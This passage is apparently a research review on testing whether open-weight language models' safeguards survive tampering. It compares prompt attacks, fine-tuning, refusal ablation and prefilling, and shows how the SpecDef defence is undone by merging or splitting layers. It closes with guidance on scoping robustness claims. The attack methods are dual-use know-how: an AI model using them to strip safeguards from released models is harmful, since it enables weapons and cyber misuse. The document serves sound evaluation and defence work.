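The toolkit measures the two factors separately. For knowledge, it checks only which of the four answer letters is most likely under the model, so a refusal can't be mistaken for ignorance. For compliance, it uses 1,111 open-ended requests about biological, chemical and cyber attacks, because older collections mostly cover ordinary crimes.

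Guessing still earns 25% on the knowledge questions, which inflates the estimate. If an attack raised compliance from 5% to 95% in a model with no dangerous knowledge, the estimate would rise from 1.25% to 23.75%, an apparent gap of 22.5 points. Rescaling accuracy so that guessing scores zero would fix this. Che and colleagues do something similar when they score unlearning.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. Their fine-tuning data for the Llama models contained just 51 harmful requests with answers. They found that the gap widens as models grow, which would be expected if larger models know more and their refusals are no harder to remove. Results on small models therefore understate the risk from large ones.

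This is the only one of the five suites that includes refusal ablation. Ablation preserved the quality of a model's answers to harmless questions better than fine-tuning did, which is a good reason to add it to the others. The toolkit can't fine-tune or ablate already quantized models, so testers can't use it to attack the reduced-precision copies that many people download.

### Would a few attacks be enough?

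Che and colleagues tested five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on 65 models, all derived from Llama 3 8B. The models' developers had used eight methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology. The prompt attacks included automated searches and a human-written prompt.

The table shows accuracy on hazardous biology, in percent, for four of the methods, each in its best version. The last column is a score out of 10 for conversation.

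| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

In tests of circuit breaking, prompts raised accuracy by 2 points, while tampering raised it by 40. Anyone who tested only with prompts might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise says that testing inputs and outputs is useful when auditing open-weight systems, but can't assess the risks from modifying the model.

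The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Only TAR resisted most of these short attacks, but the model trained with it could barely hold a conversation.

Che and colleagues next examined how the attacks relate to one another. They made a table of how much each attack raised each model's accuracy, giving more weight to models that had forgotten the hazardous material without losing other abilities. They then used principal component analysis, which finds a few underlying patterns that account for most of the differences between models. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation, so a model's results on a few well-chosen attacks were usually enough to make a good guess at its results on the rest.

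There is some reason to think a small suite of attacks would be enough, because attacks that worked in similar ways also tended to succeed on the same models. A tester with limited computing power could probably drop one of two similar prompt searches and lose little. Casper and colleagues want to know in general which attacks are necessary and which are redundant, and an analysis like this is a sensible way to start.

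But the analysis can't be used to predict the effects of attacks outside the grid, which didn't include refusal ablation, quantization or prefilling. Suppose one attack raises accuracy by 10, 20 and 30 points on three models, and a second raises it by 20, 40 and 60. The second attack's gains are double the first's on every model, so a tester who has run the first can skip the second. A third attack could still raise accuracy by 60, 5 and 30 points, and nothing in the first two sets of results would rule that out.

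The choice of models also limits the result. Most of the 65 models are successive versions that eight methods produced from one original, so they vary less than 65 independent models would. When Che and colleagues repeated the analysis with attacks on refusals, three patterns explained 96% of the variation, but this analysis included only nine models. Differences among nine models can follow at most eight independent patterns, so it is less surprising that three explain most of the variation.

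A small test suite is least reliable for defences built against one attack. SEAM withstands much fine-tuning but not ablation, and ReFAT does roughly the reverse. If the grid had contained many models like these, resistance to fine-tuning would have been a poor guide to resistance to ablation. The relationship that Che and colleagues measured on existing defences can therefore break down once developers train against a particular suite.

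Even within the grid, harmful fine-tuning differed from the other attacks, and its variants differed considerably from each other. It also gave a fairly conservative estimate of how well prompt attacks would work. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as AISI's private attacks, which most of the team couldn't see, on 60 of 65. A tester can therefore reasonably use fine-tuning as a stand-in for prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. The finding doesn't extend to other ways of changing the model, and SEAM is a counterexample.

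### When outsiders repeat the test

Casper and colleagues conclude that no framework yet covers the full range of tampering. They add that results are hard to compare because researchers measure an attack's size in different units, such as steps, tokens, computing or effort.

That problem affects their own comparison of how much training defences withstand. Inventors of defences report figures in the thousands or tens of thousands, while in outsiders' tests the defences withstand several hundred steps. Hossain and colleagues restate both figures in steps, but Casper and colleagues count the first in training examples, and a single step usually uses several examples. At 16 examples per step, the batch size in TamperBench, 10,000 examples make 625 steps, so part of the apparent gap could be a difference in units.

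The rest of the gap between developers' and outsiders' results reflects real weaknesses in the defences, as the retests of TAR showed. Outsiders searched for attack settings that would break the defence, while its developers mostly tested the settings they had planned for. Casper and colleagues also found that defences that do withstand tampering tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency.

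Casper and colleagues warn that, without common tests, developers may be tempted to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. A common test with a fixed list of attacks could create the same temptation. Booster's tuned score of 0.07 shows how good a defence can look against the attack its developer tuned it for. A benchmark would be harder to game if its makers kept some attacks private, as AISI did in Che and colleagues' study, and added new kinds of attack over time.

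### What developers publish about their own models

In October 2025, Casper and colleagues checked what developers had reported about ten popular families of open-weight language models. They looked at the most downloaded 2025 model from each developer, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Z.AI. Six of the ten reports mentioned selecting training data for safety. None mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only OpenAI, with its gpt-oss study, reported testing a model under tampering. The review acknowledges that developers may have run tests they didn't report, but downloaders can't check unpublished tests.

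Dombrowski and colleagues had reached a similar view earlier in 2025. Meta said it had assessed the risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it published neither its methods nor its results. Alibaba reported low rates of compliance with harmful requests for Qwen 2.5, but it apparently did not try to remove the model's safeguards before testing.

At least one developer published a tampering test in 2026. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released a model called Inkling on July 15 under a permissive licence, according to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026). *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company fine-tuned versions of Inkling and a smaller model to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on tasks involving weapons and cyberattacks. The company found that these versions gave no help beyond what existing open-weight models offer, but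 the post includes no scores.

Thinking Machines tested only one kind of change, fine-tuning. This gap would matter more if the company claimed that Inkling's refusals were durable, but it assumes that someone will remove them and tests what the model can do afterwards. If fine-tuning removes nearly all refusals without harming the model's abilities, also testing ablation or prefilling would add little.

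The more important omission is changes that add ability. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on dangerous subjects, but the post doesn't describe doing this with Inkling. The conclusion also depends on what else people can download. Thinking Machines says Inkling is not among the most capable models and that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that some developers have cited filtered training data as a reason why releasing a model's weights is acceptable. Fine-tuning can undo such filtering, as it did in protein models, so a developer who makes this argument should test the model by trying to train the missing material back in, not just by removing its refusals.

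The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* proposes that developers test how well a model resists abliteration before they release it openly.

Model size also limits these tests. TamperBench's main results stop at 8 billion parameters, and the Safety Gap Toolkit can fine-tune models of up to roughly 300 billion on one machine with eight high-end chips. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* reports that Moonshot puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Few attackers could fine-tune a model of that size themselves. But the prefilling attack in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, which could get past nearly all of the model's refusals, needed no training and used the same short text for every request. With the largest open-weight models, most attackers may first try the low-effort changes that all five suites leave out.

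## How should a tamper-resistance claim state its scope and its limits?

Nobody can test a model against every possible change. Qi and colleagues point to the safe industry, which has the same problem with burglars and certifies a safe against a limited attack, with the limits stated. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't show whether the safe would withstand a longer attack or other tools, such as dynamite.

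UL (2009), the American organisation behind the standard, applies the TL-15 test only to the door and front face. A safe that also resists tools on the rest of its body is rated TL-15X6, and other classes cover torches and explosives. American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* describes the test. Two skilled testers may use tools such as grinding points, drills of up to half an inch and pressure devices. The clock runs only while a tool is working. The safe fails if they open the door or make a hole of at least six square inches. According to the company's *UL Rated Safes*, the testers study the safe's drawings beforehand and have about 20 minutes to plan.

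These rules specify the permitted tools, the attackers' time and skill, and the size of hole that counts as failure, which is most of what a tamper-resistance claim needs to state. They have no obvious counterpart to the utility constraint, although a burglar who uses too much explosive also ruins the contents.

The comparison with safes is weakest on the attacker's budget. Rating a safe for fifteen minutes of attack is useful because a burglar risks being caught. Someone with a downloaded model can work for months, start again from a fresh copy after each failure, and publish the result after one success. A tamper-resistance claim therefore has to state the limit it assumes on the attacker's resources, and researchers haven't agreed on how to measure those.

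### Steps, tokens, dollars and skill

Most researchers count training steps, but Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that this number means little without the learning rate. They fine-tuned defended models on 1,020 questions from the biology part of WMDP, six questions per step, until a model answered more than 60% of 255 other questions correctly or had trained for 510 steps (three passes through the data). The table gives the average number of steps over three random seeds, with the final accuracy in brackets where the model never reached 60%.

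| Model (accuracy before the attack) | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.000005 | Rate 0.00001 | Rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama (48%) | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU (26%) | 510 (56%) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise (33%) | 510 (47%) | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR (29%) | 510 (31%) | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Strictly filtered data (41%) | – | – | 510 (48%) | 126 |

At the lowest learning rate, TAR had barely changed after 510 steps. At a rate ten times higher, the knowledge returned after about 66 steps. A developer could truthfully publish either result, but the attacker chooses the learning rate, so only the smallest number in each row is much use as a measure of security. The test also ended at step 510, so TAR might have failed at step 600.

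The undefended model's row shows how much of the delay comes from the defence. At the three higher rates in the table, the attack took roughly three to seven times as many steps with TAR as it did on the undefended model. The 60% target is above the undefended model's starting score, so part of every attack went into training the model to score higher on this test than it ever had.

Steps also differ in how much text they use. Those 66 steps used about 400 questions, whereas some of the 1,000-step attacks by Qi and colleagues used 64 texts per step, or 64,000 in all.

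Someone can change the step count without changing what the model does. In their study of rescaling, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues made one such edit to a small unlearned model, which then recovered in 25 steps instead of 280, although they ran that comparison with only one seed. They also rescaled the unfiltered biology model in the opposite direction. It then took 225 updates instead of 125 to answer 60% of its training questions correctly, longer than the filtered model's 150, even though it had lost no knowledge. A developer could rescale an unsafe model in the same way to make it look resistant.

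Counting tokens removes the differences in step size but treats all text alike. O'Brien and colleagues reported that their filtered models resisted 305 million tokens of biology text. In the table above, a strictly filtered model passed 60% after 126 steps, or about 756 multiple-choice questions, probably on the order of 100,000 tokens. The two tests measure different things, since training on questions from the same exam can teach a model how the exam works as well as biology. A reader who saw only the token counts would think the results contradicted each other.

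Measuring an attack by the number of computing operations it uses also accounts for the size of the model. This measure leaves out the effort of finding the right data, and a figure for one run leaves out the runs that failed. It isn't useful for attacks such as prefilling, which involve no training.

The dollar cost of an attack depends on who is carrying it out. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of finding a reusable jailbreak for a model from the price of a query and how common working jailbreaks are. It gives separate estimates for an attacker who screens candidates and runs the full test only on the promising ones, and for an attacker who runs the full test on every candidate. A figure in dollars also needs a date, because prices change. If computing became 30% cheaper every year, an attack that costs $10,000 today would cost about $3,400 in three years.

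Data and skill are even harder to express as numbers. Whether a hundred examples are enough depends on what they contain. UL deals with skill by always testing with experts who have seen the drawings. That makes even more sense for models, because an amateur can download an expert's work.

Each unit is misleading by itself, so a claim should give several: the compute per run, the number of runs, the source of the data and who carried out the attack. Publishing results for a range of budgets is better still. Zloczower and colleagues measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during each attack and ran the same attack on an undefended copy. With the VAA defence on Qwen3-8B, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and had fallen to 0.241 by the end, so a test of the final model alone would have missed the peak. Following earlier research on adversarial attacks, they also recommend doubling the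 length of an attack and checking that its success doesn't rise.

### SpecDef, a defence that makes training unstable

If rescaling can slow training without changing a model's answers, a developer could deliberately apply much stronger rescaling. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues do this with a method called SpecDef (spectral deformation).

It relies on a limit on the learning rate. Gradient descent, the basic form of training, moves each weight against the slope of the loss. For a single weight w with the loss ½Lw², the slope is Lw, so one step with learning rate η gives

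w_new = w − ηLw = (1 − ηL)w.

L is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes. The weight approaches its best value, zero, only if 1 − ηL lies between −1 and 1, which requires η < 2/L. With L = 10, a learning rate of 0.05 halves the weight each step. A rate of 0.3 doubles the weight's size and flips its sign each step, so training diverges.

A model has billions of weights but typically one learning rate for all of them, so the direction with the largest curvature limits progress in every other direction. Better algorithms reduce this effect but don't remove it. Even for the fastest method that uses only slopes, the guaranteed number of steps on well-behaved losses grows with the square root of L.

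Rosati and colleagues focused on curvature after considering two other ways to slow an attacker down. A developer could look for weights from which training can't escape, but these are rare and very hard to find. A developer could also move the weights far from any harmful solution, but this has worked poorly because a pretrained model is already close to good solutions for most tasks.

Rosati and colleagues raise a network's largest curvature by increasing the singular values of its weight matrices, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches its input in different directions. They prove that the largest curvature is at least some multiple of the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix. That multiple depends on the neighbouring layers and can be close to zero if their main directions don't line up, so in practice they increase several singular values in several layers at once.

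Simply stretching a layer would ruin the model, so SpecDef adds a second layer that undoes the stretch. Any weight matrix can be written as W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V only rotate or reflect and Σ contains the singular values. SpecDef multiplies the largest of these by a number α, which turns Σ into Σ̃, and replaces the layer W with two layers:

W̃ = UΣ̃Vᵀ, followed by C = UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ.

Because UᵀU = I, CW̃ = UΣΣ̃⁻¹Σ̃Vᵀ = UΣVᵀ = W. There is nothing nonlinear between the two layers, so the model produces the same outputs as before, apart from rounding.

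A small example shows why training still slows down. Suppose W = diag(2, 1), the input is (1, 1), the loss is half the squared error, and training can change only the diagonal entries. The curvature is 1 for both entries, and a learning rate of 0.5 halves the error at every step. Applying SpecDef to the larger singular value with α = 1,000 gives W̃ = diag(2000, 1) and C = diag(0.001, 1), whose product is still diag(2, 1). But the output is now 2,000 times as sensitive to the first entry of C as it was to the first entry of W. The curvature in that direction is 2,000² = 4 million, so the learning rate must stay below 0.0000005. At that rate, halving an error in the second output takes roughly 700,000 steps, even though SpecDef did not change the second singular value.

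Most people train language models with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, so the 2/L limit doesn't apply exactly. But Adam's early steps move each weight by about the learning rate, and even that small movement can ruin the output when the output is extremely sensitive to the weight.

Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had unlearned hazardous biology. They applied it by changing the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers, which takes seconds and needs no data. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning brought the model above 60% on the biology test in 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef's α set to 10,000, every fine-tuning run at every learning rate ruined the model within about 20 steps and left its accuracy near 20%. Before any attack, even an α of 1 billion changed scores on general tests by no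 more than about one point. Three optimizers that take curvature into account also failed once α was high enough.

A multiplier that is too small can backfire. When the researchers trained adapters on gpt-oss-20b at the lowest of three learning rates, α = 1,000 cut the average run from 580 steps to 16. Accuracy still averaged 67%, though at least one run ruined the model. With α = 10,000, every run ruined the model.

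The method has a high price, because it blocks harmless training too. Many people download open weights precisely in order to fine-tune them.

### Undoing SpecDef by adding or merging layers

All these results assume that the attacker trains the network as released. But C and W̃ are next to each other, so an attacker who notices this can multiply them to get W back. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this, but they didn't try to disguise the extra layers, because they had found a more general attack that would work even on disguised layers.

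The general attack splits each layer's stretch across several layers. Stretching by 1,000,000 is the same as stretching by 1,000 twice, or by 100 three times. If M is the largest singular value in a network with n weight matrices, the attacker can replace each layer with k layers and bring the largest value down to M^(1/k). Rosati and colleagues prove that this takes at most (k − 1) · n additional layers. The number of added layers therefore grows at most linearly with the size of the model, while the stretch left in each layer shrinks much faster.

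The test used Llama 3.1 8B with one stretched layer. The table shows how many steps it took to restore the model's knowledge of hazardous biology.

| Layers added by the attacker | α = 100,000 | α = 1 million | α = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Model ruined | Model ruined | Model ruined |
| 1 | 130 | Model ruined | Model ruined |
| 2 | 80 | 100 | Model ruined |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

The attack worked whenever the remaining multiplier per layer was about 316 or less and failed whenever it was 1,000 or more. A developer can freely make α ten thousand times larger, but in this test the attacker needed only two more layers to counter this.

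Stretching every layer makes the attack take more memory and computing time, because moderate stretches multiply from one layer to the next. SpecDef itself more than doubled the size of SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters. Undoing α = 100,000 then required about four times as many parameters again, and undoing α = 10 million about ten times by the researchers' count. In the second case, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. These increases matter little for a small model, but tenfold growth in a very large one could make the attack impractical for most people, provided that the developer had also found a way to stop them from simply merging the layers.

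Rosati and colleagues also prove that, under fairly standard assumptions about the network and its inputs, changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise curvature without limit while keeping the model's answers the same. They conclude that any open-weight safeguard that works by slowing down training is open to the same attack. This seems right for safeguards that change only the speed of training, but it is less clear for a model that never learned the relevant material, because faster training doesn't supply the missing text.

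A guarantee about standard training covers only the network that the developer released. SpecDef's developers could have correctly claimed that their model withstood five learning rates and four kinds of optimizer, and could even have cited a theorem, but neither would cover an attacker who merges two layers before starting to train. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues call a guarantee "attack-relative" if it holds against one specified attack and "robust" if it holds against every attack in a larger family. They add that if the family includes preparing the model before training, a guarantee stated as an amount of computing has to include the computing used for the preparation.

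### Combined attacks and informed attackers

Testing each change separately can greatly underestimate the success of a combined attack, such as restructuring followed by fine-tuning. When Kuo, Smith and Yadav attacked the SEAM version of Llama 3B in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, prefilling and refusal ablation together succeeded on 80% of requests. The two attacks' separate success rates add up to only 61%, so at least 19% of requests required the combination.

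Ten kinds of change make 90 ordered pairs, and each pair can be run with different settings, so a tester has to choose which to test. It makes sense to start with pairs in which one change prepares the model for the other, as rescaling does for fine-tuning, and pairs in which the two changes weaken a safeguard in different ways, as ablation and prefilling do.

Testers need to know how a defence works to choose good attacks. Qi and colleagues want testers to check every robustness claim with "adaptive" attacks, designed for the specific defence. They found their best attack on TAR by plotting its loss, noticing the early spike and smoothing it out. An attacker who has read the SpecDef paper can defeat the defence by multiplying some matrices, while one who has never heard of it may try several optimizers without success. Testers should therefore get the method's description and code, for the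 same reason that UL's testers get the drawings. A developer who would rather keep the method secret can't hide extra layers from anyone who opens the model's files.

### Can any claim survive if every change counts?

One objection is that no claim of tamper resistance can ever be true if every intervention counts as tampering. Tse and colleagues want worst-case analysis to cover the full range of interventions, including steering, merging, distillation and inserting backdoors. Anyone who holds the weights can also overwrite all of them with the weights of an unsafe model, which is formally a change to the weights and defeats every safeguard.

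That is correct for claims without limits, and developers should stop making them. But a developer can reasonably exclude the attack in the overwriting example, because the attacker gets nothing from the released model. Training a new model from scratch is similar, and Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers who can afford it, as do Rosati, Zeng and colleagues. Rosati and colleagues also exclude distillation. That is harder to justify, because someone who trains a second model on the released model's answers depends on the release. A developer may still have good reasons to exclude distillation, but readers should be able to see the exclusion.

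Successful fine-tuning attacks have used only a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train a model from scratch, so ruling out training from scratch still leaves a wide range of possible limits on an attacker's computing. A developer has to choose a limit within that range and give a reason for it, such as the resources of the attackers they are worried about.

A limited claim can still be useful. One safe rating, far below TL-15, covers residential containers and gives a single tester five minutes. That is good enough for some buyers, and the label doesn't overstate the protection. Similarly, a safeguard that survives only ordinary fine-tuning still protects businesses from accidents. Qi and colleagues treat this as an average-case safety problem, separate from the worst-case security problem, and a claim should make clear which one it addresses.

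A more serious worry is that developers will set the limits to fit whatever their model withstands. The best protection is to publish the known failures next to the successes. A claim that TAR resists most full fine-tuning for 500 steps would be much less misleading if developers immediately added that fine-tuning with adapters defeats it.

### One claim, before and after

Suppose a developer announces that its 8-billion-parameter model "has tamper-resistant biosecurity safeguards that withstand extensive fine-tuning". Nobody could refute this, because "extensive" has no number attached. A scoped version, with results that are just as invented, might look like this:

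- The protected property is a lack of specialist knowledge about dangerous viruses. The claim doesn't cover refusals.
- The permitted changes are full fine-tuning and adapters, on hazardous or harmless biology texts, at learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0001. The attacker may first merge, split or rescale layers in any way that leaves the model's answers unchanged.
- The attack budget is 10^19 operations per run, or about 200 million tokens for a model of this size, with 40 settings per attack and three seeds for each setting. The attackers were two outside specialists who had the defence's code, four weeks and publicly available texts.
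- The utility constraint is that an attacked model counts only if it keeps at least 90% of the undefended model's scores in general knowledge and written mathematics. The defended model keeps 96% of both at release.
- The measure of failure is an accuracy above 35% on 400 four-option questions that nobody can answer from the options alone. The worst run reached 33%, and the same attack brought an undefended copy to 71%.

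The developer then adds the limits. One run with ten times the compute reached 52%. Nobody tested what the model can do with documents in its prompt. The claim excludes distillation and training from scratch, and it applies to the files released in November 2026, identified by their checksums.

This version is longer and less impressive, but anyone can disprove it by getting a score above 35% within the stated budget. Readers can also see how thin the margin is, which they couldn't from the original announcement. With 400 questions, a score of 33% has a standard error of more than two points, so the result is within one standard error of the 35% limit.

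### What to ask about a claim

Few published claims are this complete, so readers will often have to look for the missing parts themselves. These questions find most of them:

- Does the safeguard consist of refusals or of missing knowledge, and did the test measure the right one?
- Which changes did the testers try, and which did they leave out on purpose?
- Could the attacker combine changes, or restructure the network before training it?
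- What did the single worst run achieve, as opposed to the average?
- How did an undefended copy do under the same attack?
- How many settings and random seeds did the testers try for each attack?
- How much ability had the model lost before the attack, and how much did it lose afterwards?
- Did anyone outside the developer's own team, with full knowledge of the defence, try to break it?
- At what budget did the safeguard finally fail? If the testers never reached that point, they know only that the limit is higher than what they spent.
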